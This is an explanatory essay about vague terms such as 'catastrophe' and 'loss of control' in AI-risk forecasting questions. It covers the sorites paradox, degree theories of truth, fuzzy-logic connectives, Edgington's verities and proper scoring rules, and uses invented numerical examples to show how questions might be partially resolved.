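# Degrees of Truth, Graded Catastrophe and the Partial Resolution of Forecasts

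## Vague words, borderline cases and forecasts that must resolve

A word is vague when it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the facts. "Tall" and "bald" are the standard examples. "Catastrophe" and "loss of control" are also vague. In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), "loss of control" means a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, stop or correct an AI system, though definitions differ on how severe and how lasting it has to be. Forecasters use both terms in questions about AI risks, and a forecasting question normally has to end in a yes or a no.

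Suppose a forecasting question asks "Will there be an AI catastrophe by 2035?", and everyone agrees that an AI-caused event killed 1,000 people before the deadline. Someone must now resolve the question by issuing the official answer, which a platform uses to score forecasts or a market uses to pay bets. Neither yes nor no is obviously right. Some philosophers would call the statement "there was an AI catastrophe" true to a degree, perhaps 0.7 on a scale from 0 (wholly false) to 1 (wholly true). Others would reply that only the harm comes in degrees, not the truth of the statement. A more practical proposal is to resolve the question at a number between 0 and 1, which is called partial resolution.

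### The sorites argument, with death tolls

An old argument, the sorites paradox, makes it look hopeless to find a line between catastrophes and lesser accidents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), historians usually credit it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, and its name comes from *soros*, Greek for "heap", because the textbook version counts grains of wheat. The argument runs as follows, with deaths in place of grains.

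- An AI-caused event that kills nobody is not a catastrophe.
- If an event that kills n people is not a catastrophe, then an event that kills n + 1 people is not a catastrophe either.
- Therefore an event that kills 100,000 people is not a catastrophe.

The first line is true, at least if deaths are the only harm considered, and the conclusion is absurd. The second line leads from one to the other in 100,000 small steps. Each step is hard to deny, because one more death makes an event worse but does not seem to turn an accident into a catastrophe. The same reasoning also works in reverse. If we start from 100,000 deaths, which is surely a catastrophe, and take them away one at a time, we conclude that an event that kills nobody is a catastrophe.

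The second line therefore seems to be the false one, but rejecting it implies a sharp cutoff. If the step does not always hold, then in standard logic there is some number n such that n deaths are not a catastrophe and n + 1 deaths are. Bivalence, the principle that every meaningful statement is either true or false, has the same consequence. The statement "this many deaths would be a catastrophe" is false at the bottom of the scale and true at the top, so if it is always one or the other, adding a single death must change it from false to true at some point, perhaps at 413 deaths or at 7,306. Hardly anyone believes that the meaning of the English word sets such a cutoff.

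In *Vagueness*, Mahtani (2018) counts the epistemic theory, supervaluationism and the degree theory of truth among the most popular replies. According to the epistemic theory, "catastrophe" has a sharp boundary, but nobody can know where it lies. According to supervaluationism, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the line, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Degree theories, which belong to the family of many-valued logics, give borderline statements a value between 0 and 1.

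Each of these views has drawbacks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even defenders of epistemicism grant that it is intuitively implausible. Supervaluationists have to accept that "some number of deaths is the cut-off" is true, since it is true wherever one draws the line, while denying that one can truly say of any particular number that it is the cut-off. Neither view is much help to the person who has to resolve the question about the 1,000 deaths. If epistemicism is right, one of the two verdicts is correct, but she cannot find out which. If supervaluationism is right, and acceptable lines fall on both sides of 1,000, neither verdict is correct. Either way, she has to base a yes or a no on something other than the meaning of the word.

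### Ignorance, ambiguity and bad drafting

Plenty of disputed forecasts have nothing to do with vagueness, and the remedies differ, so it pays to separate the cases.

Doubt about whether a word applies most often comes from ignorance of the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy who looks as if he may or may not be obese. His mother can calculate his body mass index and then consult a weight-for-height chart, and each test may remove some of the doubt. He is a borderline case in the full sense only if no possible inquiry would settle the matter. Similarly, if investigators cannot tell whether an event killed 400 people or 4,000, they can keep counting. But once everyone agrees that it killed 1,000, they are still just as unsure whether it was a "catastrophe", and more counting cannot help.

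In practice, the two kinds of doubt occur together. On Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, a commenter on *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* suggested that the CrowdStrike failure (a faulty software update that crashed computers around the world in 2024) might already count, if ChatGPT or something similar wrote the bug behind it. Who or what wrote the bug is a matter of fact. But someone replied that they would hesitate to attribute the failure fully to AI if a human had reviewed, edited and submitted the code. That doubt is about how much human review it takes before "caused by AI" stops applying, which no server log can show. The question's author decided that a year with borderline events and no clear ones would resolve as "N/A", which avoids an arbitrary verdict but discards whatever value that year's forecasts had.

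A phrase is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning. "An AI catastrophe" might mean a catastrophe that an AI system causes or one that befalls an AI company, such as a fire that destroys its main data centre. Whoever wrote the question can clear this up by saying which they meant, since both meanings are ordinary English. They cannot settle a borderline case this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "child". A speaker can declare that he meant "young person" and not "offspring", but he cannot make the word literally mean "anyone under eighteen" by intending it. Ambiguity and vagueness also affect beliefs differently. Someone who learns that "bachelor" can also mean a male seal still believes that all bachelors are men, but someone who learns that his ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" should become less sure that it is seaworthy.

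Some questions are unclear only because they lack details. Morgan (2006), in *Regulation under Uncertainty*, describes the clairvoyant test for these. A question passes if someone who knew the future could answer it without asking for clarification. "The retail price of gasoline in 2008" fails because the clairvoyant would need to know the place, time of year and octane. Once those details are added, the question has an answer. "Will there be an AI catastrophe?" also fails, but because "catastrophe" is vague. A clairvoyant who could see every detail of the event that causes the 1,000 deaths would still have to ask what counts as a catastrophe.

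The obvious fix is to supply a number anyway. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* counts deaths instead of using the word "catastrophe", and relies on an official report or a credible article from a major news organisation. This is good practice. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation (2026)* includes a rough standard for such questions: ten people who looked at the question and the source should broadly agree on the outcome. A count of deaths meets that standard far better than "catastrophe" does. But a threshold of 1,000 deaths replaces the original question with a related one, and doesn't establish where catastrophes begin. People can sensibly debate whether the threshold is simple, useful and close to ordinary usage. If AI is blamed for 999 deaths, the question resolves "no", and anyone who wanted to know about catastrophes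 learns less from that answer than it might seem.

Some phrases are hard to define even this way. In *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a question designer recalls wanting to stay close to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of "existential catastrophe". Even after interviewing experts, the team struggled to find satisfying resolution criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" and, above all, for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. No official statistic seems to measure either.

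A definition can also replace one vague word with others. According to Quartz, the prediction market Polymarket ruled in January 2026 that the US raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro and killed 75 people was not an invasion. Its contract covered only an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". The dispute that followed is partly about a fact, what the people who ordered the raid intended. It is also about how much control counts as "control", because the definition replaced borderline cases of "invasion" with borderline cases of "control".

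Traders can agree about such a case and still lose. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill (2026)* describes a market on whether US forces would enter Iran. After a rescue operation involving an F-15E fighter, traders drove the price of "yes" almost to zero because they agreed that a rescue was not "entering". The outside service that settles the contracts then resolved the market to "yes". One statistical test of trading skill classifies those who had bet on "no" as unskilled losers. The paper rightly calls this misleading, because they had responded to public information about an ambiguous criterion and misjudged how the service would interpret it.

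### Degrees of belief and an invented example

Before a question's date arrives, forecasters also face ordinary uncertainty about what will happen. A degree of belief, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident someone is in a statement. Morgan treats probability as a person's degree of belief that an event will occur, given everything relevant they know. This probability is personal but not arbitrary, because it must obey the laws of probability and fit the available data.

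Forecasters use numerical probabilities partly because people interpret words such as "likely" so differently. Morgan reports that when members of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board and other participants at a meeting gave the lowest probability of a substance causing cancer that they would call "likely", their answers spanned four orders of magnitude. Numerical forecasts solve that problem, but the event being forecast can still be vague, as when a forecaster gives a 4 per cent probability to a catastrophe that nobody has defined.

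The table below shows both kinds of number. All its figures are invented. Exactly one of the four outcomes will happen, and the deaths are the total from a single AI-caused event.

| Outcome (invented) | Deaths | Probability | Degree of truth of "catastrophe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.7 |
| D | 100,000 | 0.01 | 1 |

The probabilities are the forecaster's degrees of belief today. When the date arrives, one will rise to 1 and the other three will drop to 0. The values in the last column will stay the same. Even if outcome C happens and everyone knows it, the 0.7 will not change, because on the degree theorist's view it never measured anyone's lack of information. An epistemicist or a supervaluationist would remove the column.

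The table shows how much the word matters even without that column. Suppose the resolver draws a sharp line. If she counts 30 deaths as a catastrophe, the probability of a yes is 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.10. If her line falls above 30 and no higher than 1,000, it is 0.04. If only outcome D qualifies, it is 0.01. So two forecasters who agree on the probability of every outcome could publish forecasts that differ by a factor of ten. In this example, the borderline outcomes make up 0.09 of the 0.10 probability that anyone dies.

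### How yes-or-no forecasts earn a score

Prediction markets typically trade binary contracts, which pay out depending on whether a specified event occurs (National Law Review, *Prediction Markets Overview*). Forecasting platforms and tournaments more often award scores, and the usual scoring rules also code the outcome as 1 for yes or 0 for no.

A scoring rule should be proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The most natural rule, which scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the correct answer, is not proper. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting platform Metaculus applies this rule to the question of whether a fair die will land on six. An honest forecaster reports 1/6 and can expect a score of about 0.72. A forecaster who believes the same thing but reports 5 per cent can expect 0.80, so the rule rewards her for exaggerating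 her confidence.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, avoids this by squaring the error. If p is the forecast and x is the outcome, the score is (p − x)², and lower is better. (Some users add up the squared errors for both answers, which doubles every figure.) If the question resolves no, the forecaster who says 0.04 scores 0.04² = 0.0016. If it resolves yes, she scores (0.04 − 1)² = 0.9216, close to the worst possible score of 1. To see that the rule is proper, let q be her real degree of belief. Her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She controls only the first term, which is smallest when p = q.

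The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the correct answer. It is never above 0, and higher is better. The same forecast of 0.04 scores ln 0.96 ≈ −0.04 if the answer is no and ln 0.04 ≈ −3.22 if it is yes. This rule is proper too, because the expected score, q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), has zero slope only at p = q. It differs from the Brier score mainly in that it penalises confident mistakes more heavily. By Metaculus's figures, a forecaster who moves from 99 to 99.9 per cent gains about 0.009 if she is right and loses a further 2.3 if she is wrong.

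That severity is awkward when the wording is vague. Suppose that outcome C occurs, with its 1,000 deaths, and that the forecaster had said 0.04. Nobody set a threshold in advance, so the resolver must decide whether C counts as a catastrophe. If it does, her Brier score is 0.9216 and her logarithmic score is −3.22; if it doesn't, they are 0.0016 and −0.04. A colleague who took "catastrophe" to mean something like outcome D, and said 0.01, would do even worse after a yes, with a logarithmic score of −4.61, even though the two forecasters had agreed on the chance of every outcome in the table.

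## The view that an outcome can be a catastrophe to a degree

A degree theorist would say that in outcome C the statement "there was an AI catastrophe" is true to degree 0.7. A yes would overstate its truth by 0.3 and a no would understate it by 0.7, so the degree theorist would accept neither verdict.

The logic behind this view goes back to 1930, when Jan Łukasiewicz and Alfred Tarski published axioms for a logic whose truth values run from 0 to 1. In 1965 the engineer Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets, to which things can belong partly, and the computer scientist Joseph Goguen then used them to develop a logic of inexact concepts. The philosopher Kenton Machina argued in 1976 that Łukasiewicz's logic suits vague language. These theories are truth-functional, meaning that the degree of truth of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of truth of its parts (*Fuzzy Logic*, Stanford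 Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Smith's *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008) tries to persuade philosophers that truth comes in degrees. Fermüller (2010), in a review with the same title, called this no simple feat, because philosophers had almost universally rejected theories of vagueness based on fuzzy logic.

### Smith's definition of vagueness

According to Smith, a predicate F, such as "is tall" or "is a catastrophe", is vague if, whenever two things are very similar in the respects that matter for F, the statements that they are F are very similar in respect of truth. He calls this condition Closeness. "Weighs over 20 kilograms" does not meet it, because it is false of a suitcase that weighs 19.99 kilograms and true of one that weighs 20.01. "Is heavy" does meet it, because it seems about equally true of both suitcases. In the same way, "killed at least 1,000 people" is precise and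 "was a catastrophe" is vague.

The definition needs a further condition, because otherwise a word that applied equally well to everything would satisfy it. As Fermüller sets it out, there must be a set of things in which a chain of very similar neighbours links any two members, even though some members differ widely in how true it is that they are F. Death tolls from 0 to 100,000 form such a set, since each toll is one death away from the next, and a toll of 0 is clearly not a catastrophe while a toll of 100,000 clearly is.

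The second line of the sorites argument implies that one more death makes no difference at all to whether an event is a catastrophe. Philosophers call this property tolerance, a term the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Crispin Wright. It is a stronger principle than closeness, which allows one death to make a small difference. Smith thinks the argument is so tempting because in many circumstances we act as if we believed in tolerance, since the difference is too small to matter. But over 100,000 steps, small differences can add up to the full difference between true and false.

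Smith uses closeness to argue for degrees of truth. Under bivalence, two neighbouring events somewhere in the series must get opposite values, which are as far apart in respect of truth as possible. He calls this the jolt problem. He argues that a third value, such as "indeterminate", would not solve it. Truth and falsity are complete opposites, so "no third truth status can be very close to both of them", and there would still be a jolt on entering or leaving the middle zone. He concludes that there must be many values. He uses the whole continuum from 0 to 1 but admits that a large finite number might do.

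Cobreros, Égré and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance and Degrees of Truth*, think that three values are enough. If the middle value means "both true and false", a statement with that value shares truth with the true statements and falsity with the false ones. They compare it to grey, meaning the whole region between black and white, which is close to both. On this reading, the series never goes directly from a statement that is simply true to one that is simply false. This may well be enough for a theory of valid argument, but it would be less useful for resolving a forecast, because outcomes B and C, with 30 and 1,000 deaths, would get the same middle value.

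Other opponents reject the definition itself. Epistemicists believe that two neighbouring statements have either the same truth value or opposite ones, so they are never close in truth without being equal. Weatherson (2004) points out in *Three Objections to Smith on Vagueness* that if epistemicism is right about "tall", then "tall" isn't vague by Smith's definition. The definition can therefore seem to beg the question, but Fermüller thinks this charge is misdirected, because Smith offers the definition as the core of his own theory and defends it against rival theories. That seems fair, but it means that Closeness can't be used as a neutral premise to prove that truth has degrees. It persuades only people who already feel that a single death could not change "this was a catastrophe" from wholly false to wholly true.

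### A curve for "catastrophe"

To apply the theory to a particular word, we need a membership function, a rule that turns measurable features of an event into a degree of truth. The invented example already fixes four points for "catastrophe": 0 deaths gives a degree of 0, 30 gives 0.3, 1,000 gives 0.7 and 100,000 gives 1. Here is one simple way to fill the gaps between these points.

- From 0 to 30 deaths, each death adds 0.01.
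- From 30 to 1,000 deaths, the degree rises from 0.3 to 0.7 with the logarithm of the toll, so that each doubling adds about 0.08.
- From 1,000 to 100,000 deaths, it rises from 0.7 to 1, again with the logarithm but more slowly, at 0.15 for each tenfold increase.
- Above 100,000 deaths, it stays at 1.

An event that kills 100 people is then a catastrophe to degree 0.44, and one that kills 10,000 is a catastrophe to degree 0.85. The curve satisfies Closeness, since no single death raises the degree by more than 0.01, and the 1,001st raises it by less than 0.0001. A rule that jumped from 0 to 1 at 1,000 deaths would also be a membership function, but for a precise term. Nothing in the theory singles out this curve, and Smith thinks a vague word has many acceptable ones.

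Real curves may be less smooth. In Weatherson's example, two friends agree to meet for lunch at no exact time, and the one who is waiting becomes noticeably more irritated when the clock reaches quarter past twelve. For her, the degree of truth of "he's late" might jump from 0.6 to 0.8 at that moment. "Late" would then violate Closeness but still be vague. Weatherson expects such jumps wherever people measure something in units with conventionally important divisions. Death tolls seem to be such a case. If people care a great deal about whether a toll has reached 1,000, the curve for "catastrophe" jumps there.

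Weatherson reports an amendment by Smith that counts a predicate as partly vague if it satisfies Closeness over some part of its range. That would probably cover this case, because the curve would still rise gently between 0 and 999 deaths. The example is also a stronger objection to the definition than to the idea of degrees, since a jump from 0.6 to 0.8 is a jump between degrees of truth.

### "Loss of control" needs a rule for combining dimensions

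The scale for "catastrophe" used only deaths, but "loss of control" depends on at least two things, how badly control fails and how long the failure lasts. Suppose, again with invented scales, that severity is the share of the operators' stop and correction commands that fail, and that persistence rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the first 30 days. In outcome C, 80 per cent of these commands fail and the operators need 18 days to regain control, so severity is 0.8 and persistence is 18/30, or 0.6.

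These two numbers must be combined into one. Their average is 0.7, their product is 0.48 and their minimum is 0.6. The average is flawed because a total loss of control lasting one minute would score slightly above 0.5, with its severity making up for its brevity. The minimum avoids this by requiring a loss of control to be both serious and lasting to score highly. The invented example uses the minimum, so outcome C is a loss of control to degree 0.6.

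The choice of rule can change which of two events ranks higher. Suppose 90 per cent of commands fail for 15 days in one event (0.9 and 0.5), and 60 per cent fail for 18 days in another (0.6 and 0.6). The longer event is more truly a loss of control by the minimum (0.6 against 0.5), but less so by the average (0.6 against 0.7) and by the product. Two people could therefore accept both scales and all the facts and still disagree about the order.

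In *True, Truer, Truest*, Weatherson (2005) argues that two claims can be such that neither is truer and they aren't equally true, just as two people can be such that neither is smarter and they aren't equally smart. If he is right, numbers between 0 and 1 are the wrong way to represent degrees of truth, because one of any two different numbers is always larger. A degree theorist can reply that whoever writes the question should state the combining rule in advance. That is sound advice, but it makes the question writer decide much that one might have hoped the meaning of "loss of control" would settle.

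### Rules for "not", "and", "or" and "if"

Taking the minimum treats "serious" and "lasting" as if "and" joined them. Truth-functional theories have such rules for all the logical words, and there are several for "and". In the table, a is the degree to which outcome C is a catastrophe (0.7), and b is the degree to which it is a loss of control (0.6).

| Connective | Rule | Value in outcome C |
|---|---|---|
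| Negation: "not a catastrophe" | 1 − a | 0.3 |
| Weak conjunction: "a catastrophe and a loss of control" | min(a, b) | 0.6 |
| Strong conjunction: the same words | max(0, a + b − 1) | 0.3 |
| Product conjunction: the same words | a × b | 0.42 |
| Disjunction: "a catastrophe or a loss of control" | max(a, b) | 0.7 |
| Łukasiewicz conditional: "if a catastrophe, then a loss of control" | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 0.9 |

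When every value is 0 or 1, all these rules give the same results as standard logic. The three conjunctions give different results only in borderline cases.

One way to understand the three conjunctions is to treat a degree as the share of competent speakers who accept a statement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as voting semantics. Suppose that 70 out of 100 speakers would call outcome C a catastrophe and 60 would call it a loss of control. The number who would say both depends on how the two groups overlap. If the speakers differ only in how strict they are, and each is equally strict about both terms, then the 60 are all among the 70, so 60 would say both, which matches the minimum. If the groups overlap as little as possible, 30 would say both, which matches the strong conjunction. If a speaker's opinion on one term is no guide to her opinion on the other, about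 42 would, which matches the product. Logicians also want a strong conjunction because relying twice on a partly true premise may be riskier than relying on it once. Under the strong conjunction, "C is a catastrophe" combined with itself drops from 0.7 to 0.4.

In outcome C, the answer to a question such as "Will there be an AI catastrophe that involves a loss of control?" could be 0.6, 0.3 or 0.42, depending on which "and" the question writer had in mind. Fermüller thinks that "and" has different meanings in natural language, so it would be a mistake to expect logic to determine a single one.

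A conditional is wholly true when its "then" part is at least as true as its "if" part. Otherwise, its degree of truth is 1 minus the difference between them. In 1974 Robin Giles derived this rule from a betting game in which players pay their opponent a dollar each time a simple statement they have asserted fails a test, for example when a speaker picked at random rejects it. Suppose that "C is a catastrophe" fails 30 per cent of the time and "C is a loss of control" fails 40 per cent of the time. If Ann asserts "if C is a catastrophe, then C is a loss of control", she must assert the second part if her opponent asserts the first. He does so because he expects to pay 30 cents and receive 40. Ann's expected net loss is therefore 10 cents, and the conditional is true to degree 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If Ann asserts the reverse conditional, her opponent would expect to lose money by asserting its "if"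 part, so he doesn't. Ann loses nothing, and the reverse conditional is wholly true.

### The answer to the sorites

We can run the sorites argument downwards from outcome D, using a series of 101 events. The first kills 100,000 people, the last kills nobody, and each event after the first is a catastrophe to a degree 0.01 lower than the one before. On the curve above, each early step cuts the toll by about 14 per cent, and each of the last thirty removes one death. The argument starts from the premise that the first event is a catastrophe and adds 100 conditionals of the form "if this event is a catastrophe, so is the next".

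By Łukasiewicz's rule, each conditional is true to degree 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, so it's unsurprising that we find them hard to deny. But each one we use lowers the degree of truth that the argument guarantees for its conclusion. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents, a step of reasoning is sound if its conclusion is at least as true as the strong conjunction of its premises. The guaranteed degree is therefore 1 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.99 after one step and 0.99 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.98 after two. It falls to 0.7 after 30 steps, when the argument reaches outcome C with its 1,000 deaths, and to 0.3 after 70 steps, at outcome B. After 100 steps it is 0, and the argument gives no support to the claim that an event that kills nobody is a catastrophe.

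The theory also deals with the sharp cutoff that seemed to follow from denying the second line. The claim that every step holds is as true as its least true instance, 0.99, so its denial is true only to degree 0.01. With the strong conjunction, "some event in the series is a catastrophe and the next one is not" is also true only to degree 0.01, so the claim that there is a sharp boundary is almost entirely false. With the weak conjunction, the same sentence is true to degree 0.5, because around the middle of the series it is about half true that an event is a catastrophe and about half true that the next one isn't, and the weak conjunction takes the smaller of the two values.

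The solution also depends on the choice of conditional. The conditional that goes with the product conjunction has the value b/a whenever b is smaller than a. This is 0.99 at the top of the series, but 0.5 for the step from two deaths to one and 0 for the step from one death to none. The conditional that goes with the minimum has the value b in that case, so the conditionals get steadily less true down the series. Of the three, only Łukasiewicz's conditional gives every step the value 0.99.

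Oddly, Smith doesn't use it. As Cobreros and colleagues point out, he reads "if A then B" as "not A, or B", with the value max(1 − a, b), which makes the conditionals in the middle of the series only half true. He can accept that because Closeness already explains why we find the argument tempting, and in return he keeps classical logic. According to *Nicholas JJ Smith*, Williams's (2011) review of the book, Smith counts an argument as valid if its conclusion is at least 0.5 true whenever its premises are all more than 0.5 true. By that standard every classically valid argument stays valid, including the sorites, but two of the sorites's conditionals are exactly 0.5 true, which is too low for a premise.

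Fermüller considers this a considerable drawback because validity no longer means that the conclusion meets the same standard of truth as the premises. Adding Łukasiewicz's conditional to the language also breaks the match with classical logic. So far, then, a degree theorist can have conditionals that are all nearly true or a fully classical logic, but not both.

### Does "worse than" show that truth has degrees?

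Things can differ in harm, height or typicality without any difference in how true it is that a word applies to them. So the fact that outcome C is worse than outcome B, and more of a catastrophe, does not by itself show that it is truer that C is a catastrophe, as a short argument for degrees of truth would have it. An event that kills a million people is much worse than outcome D, yet both are catastrophes to degree 1. *Vagueness and linguistics* gives the example of a penguin, which is a less typical bird than a robin but is not less of a bird.

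Linguists who study vague words mostly don't use degrees of truth. According to Fermüller, almost all their models treat each statement as either true or false and explain vagueness through context and a certain looseness in meaning. A competent speaker who knows all the facts about a borderline case can either accept or reject the word. Fermüller thinks most linguists would call degrees of truth unnecessary, though not outright wrong.

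Degree theorists can concede that comparatives alone prove nothing. Their case rests on events between clear non-catastrophes and clear catastrophes, where more deaths seem both to make an event worse and to make the word "catastrophe" fit it better. The dispute is then whether "fits better" can mean "is truer". Dorr (2005), in *Vagueness and many-valued logic*, observes that we occasionally call one sentence truer than another, although it isn't clear how we think this works. As a test, he suggests ranking sentences such as "a 6-foot-6 person is tall" from truest to least true.

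Weatherson has a cleverer argument that we understand "truer". It takes the theory with values from 0 to 1 and reinterprets it so that only 1 counts as true and every lower number is a different way of being false. The mathematics stays the same, but the new theory is a terrible response to the sorites because it makes all 100 conditionals false. It is obviously a different theory from the original, yet the only difference is that a statement at 0.99 is truer than one at 0.3 on the original reading, while both are just false on the new one. If we grasp this difference, we must already understand "truer".

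The argument is good, but it shows only that the idea of degrees of truth is intelligible. It leaves open whether statements about catastrophes have such degrees, and it does not justify giving any statement a value such as 0.7. Weatherson himself accepts that some statements are truer than others but rejects numerical degrees of truth.

### What a reader learns from a verdict of 0.7

If we accept the numbers anyway, we can compare the verdicts on the four outcomes. With a cutoff at 1,000 deaths, A and B resolve no, and C and D resolve yes. Someone who reads only "yes" can't tell whether the event killed 1,000 people or 100,000. An event that kills 999 people resolves no, just like one that kills nobody. The degree theorist assigns the four outcomes 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, and gives the event with 999 deaths 0.6999, practically the same as outcome C. If the resolver has published her curve, a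 reader can also work back from 0.7 to a toll of 1,000.

That doesn't work for "loss of control". A verdict of 0.6 could mean that 80 per cent of commands failed for 18 days, or that 60 per cent failed for a year. A reader who wants the facts would learn more from a published death toll than from any verdict. The degree adds a judgement about the word, namely how close the event came to what the question asked about. The 0.7 still doesn't mean the facts are in doubt. Smith makes a further claim about belief, that someone who knows all the facts should also believe the statement to degree 0.7.

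Much of this holds even if the rules for compound statements are wrong. Williams was struck by how much one can do with degrees of truth for basic sentences, and by how little depends on the way they combine. To resolve "Will there be an AI catastrophe by 2035?", the resolver needs only a curve that shows the degree to which each outcome is a catastrophe. She needs a rule for "and" only when a question joins two vague terms. Williams is unconvinced by Smith's rules for such cases, which make some outright contradictions partly true, and he recommends degrees of truth that are not truth-functional to readers who share his doubts.

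## The view that degrees of truth combine like probabilities

The doubt about partly true contradictions is much older than Smith's book. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine (1975) imagined a blob whose colour lies on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite, meaning neither true nor false. Joining "the blob is pink" to itself with "and" adds nothing, so the result is still indefinite. But "the blob is pink and the blob is red" is false, because the two colours exclude each other. So two indefinite statements sometimes make an indefinite conjunction and sometimes a false one.

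Fine calls this penumbral connection, meaning that logical relations can hold between statements even when both are borderline. The boundary of "red" may be unsettled, but wherever it moves, the boundary of "non-red" moves with it. Sentences with "or" and "all" show the same connection. "The blob is pink or red" is true, since those are the only colours it could be, though neither half is true on its own. Several pretenders to a throne may each be a borderline case of the rightful monarch, but "all the pretenders are the rightful monarch" is false.

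Fine compares the mistake to building a logic of possibility on the three values "necessary", "impossible" and "contingent". The conjunction of two contingent statements (ones that could be true and could be false) can be contingent or impossible, and the label "contingent" alone doesn't determine which.

He adds that more truth values won't help. His argument applies to any many-valued theory on which a conjunction of indefinite statements must be indefinite, including the theory that uses the minimum. It doesn't apply to the strong conjunction, which can give a conjunction of two half-true statements the value 0, but the strong conjunction fails on a different sentence.

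### An event and its exact twin

On the curve for "catastrophe", an AI-caused event that kills 173 people is a catastrophe to degree 0.5, so "it is not a catastrophe" is also true to degree 0.5. Under the minimum rule, "it is and it is not a catastrophe" is true to degree 0.5 as well. Many people, including Fine, expect it to be true to degree 0, and the strong conjunction gives this result, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.

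Now suppose a second event matches the first in every relevant respect, including its 173 deaths. Anyone who calls one of them a catastrophe has to call the other one too. "Both events are catastrophes" therefore seems exactly as true as "the first event is a catastrophe", which is true to degree 0.5. The minimum correctly gives 0.5. The strong conjunction gives 0, as if the sentence were a contradiction, and the product wrongly gives 0.25 for both sentences.

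No truth-functional rule for "and" can give both expected answers. Such a rule is a function f whose only inputs are the two degrees. Both degrees are 0.5 in each sentence, so f(0.5, 0.5) would have to be 0 for the contradiction and 0.5 for the twins, but a function can't give two outputs for one input. To keep a truth-functional "and", one must either reject one of the expected answers or claim that the word has a different meaning in each sentence.

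The problem would show up in a forecasting question about how many AI catastrophes will happen by 2035. Suppose only the twin events happen. The table gives the degree of truth of each possible count. In the three truth-functional columns, "or" takes the larger value, and the last column uses a theory by the philosopher Dorothy Edgington.

| Statement about the twin events | Minimum | Strong conjunction | Product | Edgington |
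|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first is and is not a catastrophe | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Neither is a catastrophe | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Exactly one is a catastrophe | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Both are catastrophes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Total for the three counts | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

The three counts exclude one another and cover every possibility, but only Edgington's figures for them always add up to 1. If a market paid a dollar times the degree of truth on each count, someone who held one contract of each kind would collect $1.50 under the minimum rule, nothing under the strong conjunction and 75 cents under the product, instead of a dollar.

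### Edgington's verities

Edgington (1997), in *Vagueness by degrees*, keeps the numbers but gives up truth-functionality. Her degrees, which she calls verities, obey the laws of probability. The verity of "not A" is still 1 minus the verity of A, but the rule for "and" is new:

v(A and B) = v(A) × v(B given A)

The second factor is the conditional verity of B given A. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, explains this as the value B would have on "the hypothetical decision to count A as definitely true". This decision requires no new information. We already know that the event killed 173 people; we only suppose that we have decided to call it a catastrophe, and ask what else we would then have to say.

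If we count the event as a catastrophe, "it is not a catastrophe" has the value 0, so the contradiction gets 0.5 × 0 = 0. If we count one of the twin events as a catastrophe, we must count the other as one too, so the sentence about the twins gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Both values are right because the conditional verity depends on how the two statements are related, which can't be worked out from their separate degrees.

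Keefe illustrates the idea with two borderline tall men, Tim and the slightly shorter Tek. If Tek counts as tall, Tim must as well, so the verity of "Tim is tall" given "Tek is tall" is 1. Counting Tim as tall doesn't settle whether Tek is, but Edgington thinks it rescales the remaining borderline cases and puts Tek near the top, so the verity of "Tek is tall" rises to just under 1.

The same reasoning applies to two events with the death tolls of outcomes B (30 deaths) and C (1,000 deaths), which are catastrophes to degrees 0.3 and 0.7. If 30 deaths are enough, 1,000 certainly are, so "both are catastrophes" has verity 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The order of the two statements can't matter, so 0.7 times the verity of B given C must also be 0.3. Counting C as a catastrophe therefore raises the verity of B from 0.3 to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. "B is a catastrophe and C is not" has verity 0.3 × 0 = 0. The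 minimum rule gives it 0.3, although it would mean that 30 deaths make a catastrophe and 1,000 don't.

The calculation is less clear when the two statements use different words. Outcome C is a catastrophe to degree 0.7 and a loss of control to degree 0.6. To find the degree of the conjunction, we need to know how true it would be that C was a loss of control if we decided to call it a catastrophe. If that decision makes no difference, the answer is still 0.6, and the conjunction gets the product, 0.42. But the laws of probability allow the conjunction any value from 0.3, which the strong conjunction gives, to 0.6, which the minimum gives. It is hard to see what could determine the right value. Keefe has doubts about conditional verities in all but the simplest cases, such as the step from Tek to Tim, and this example supports her doubts. Instead of choosing a rule, a question writer who joins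 two vague terms now has to choose a number.

### Long arguments with nearly true premises

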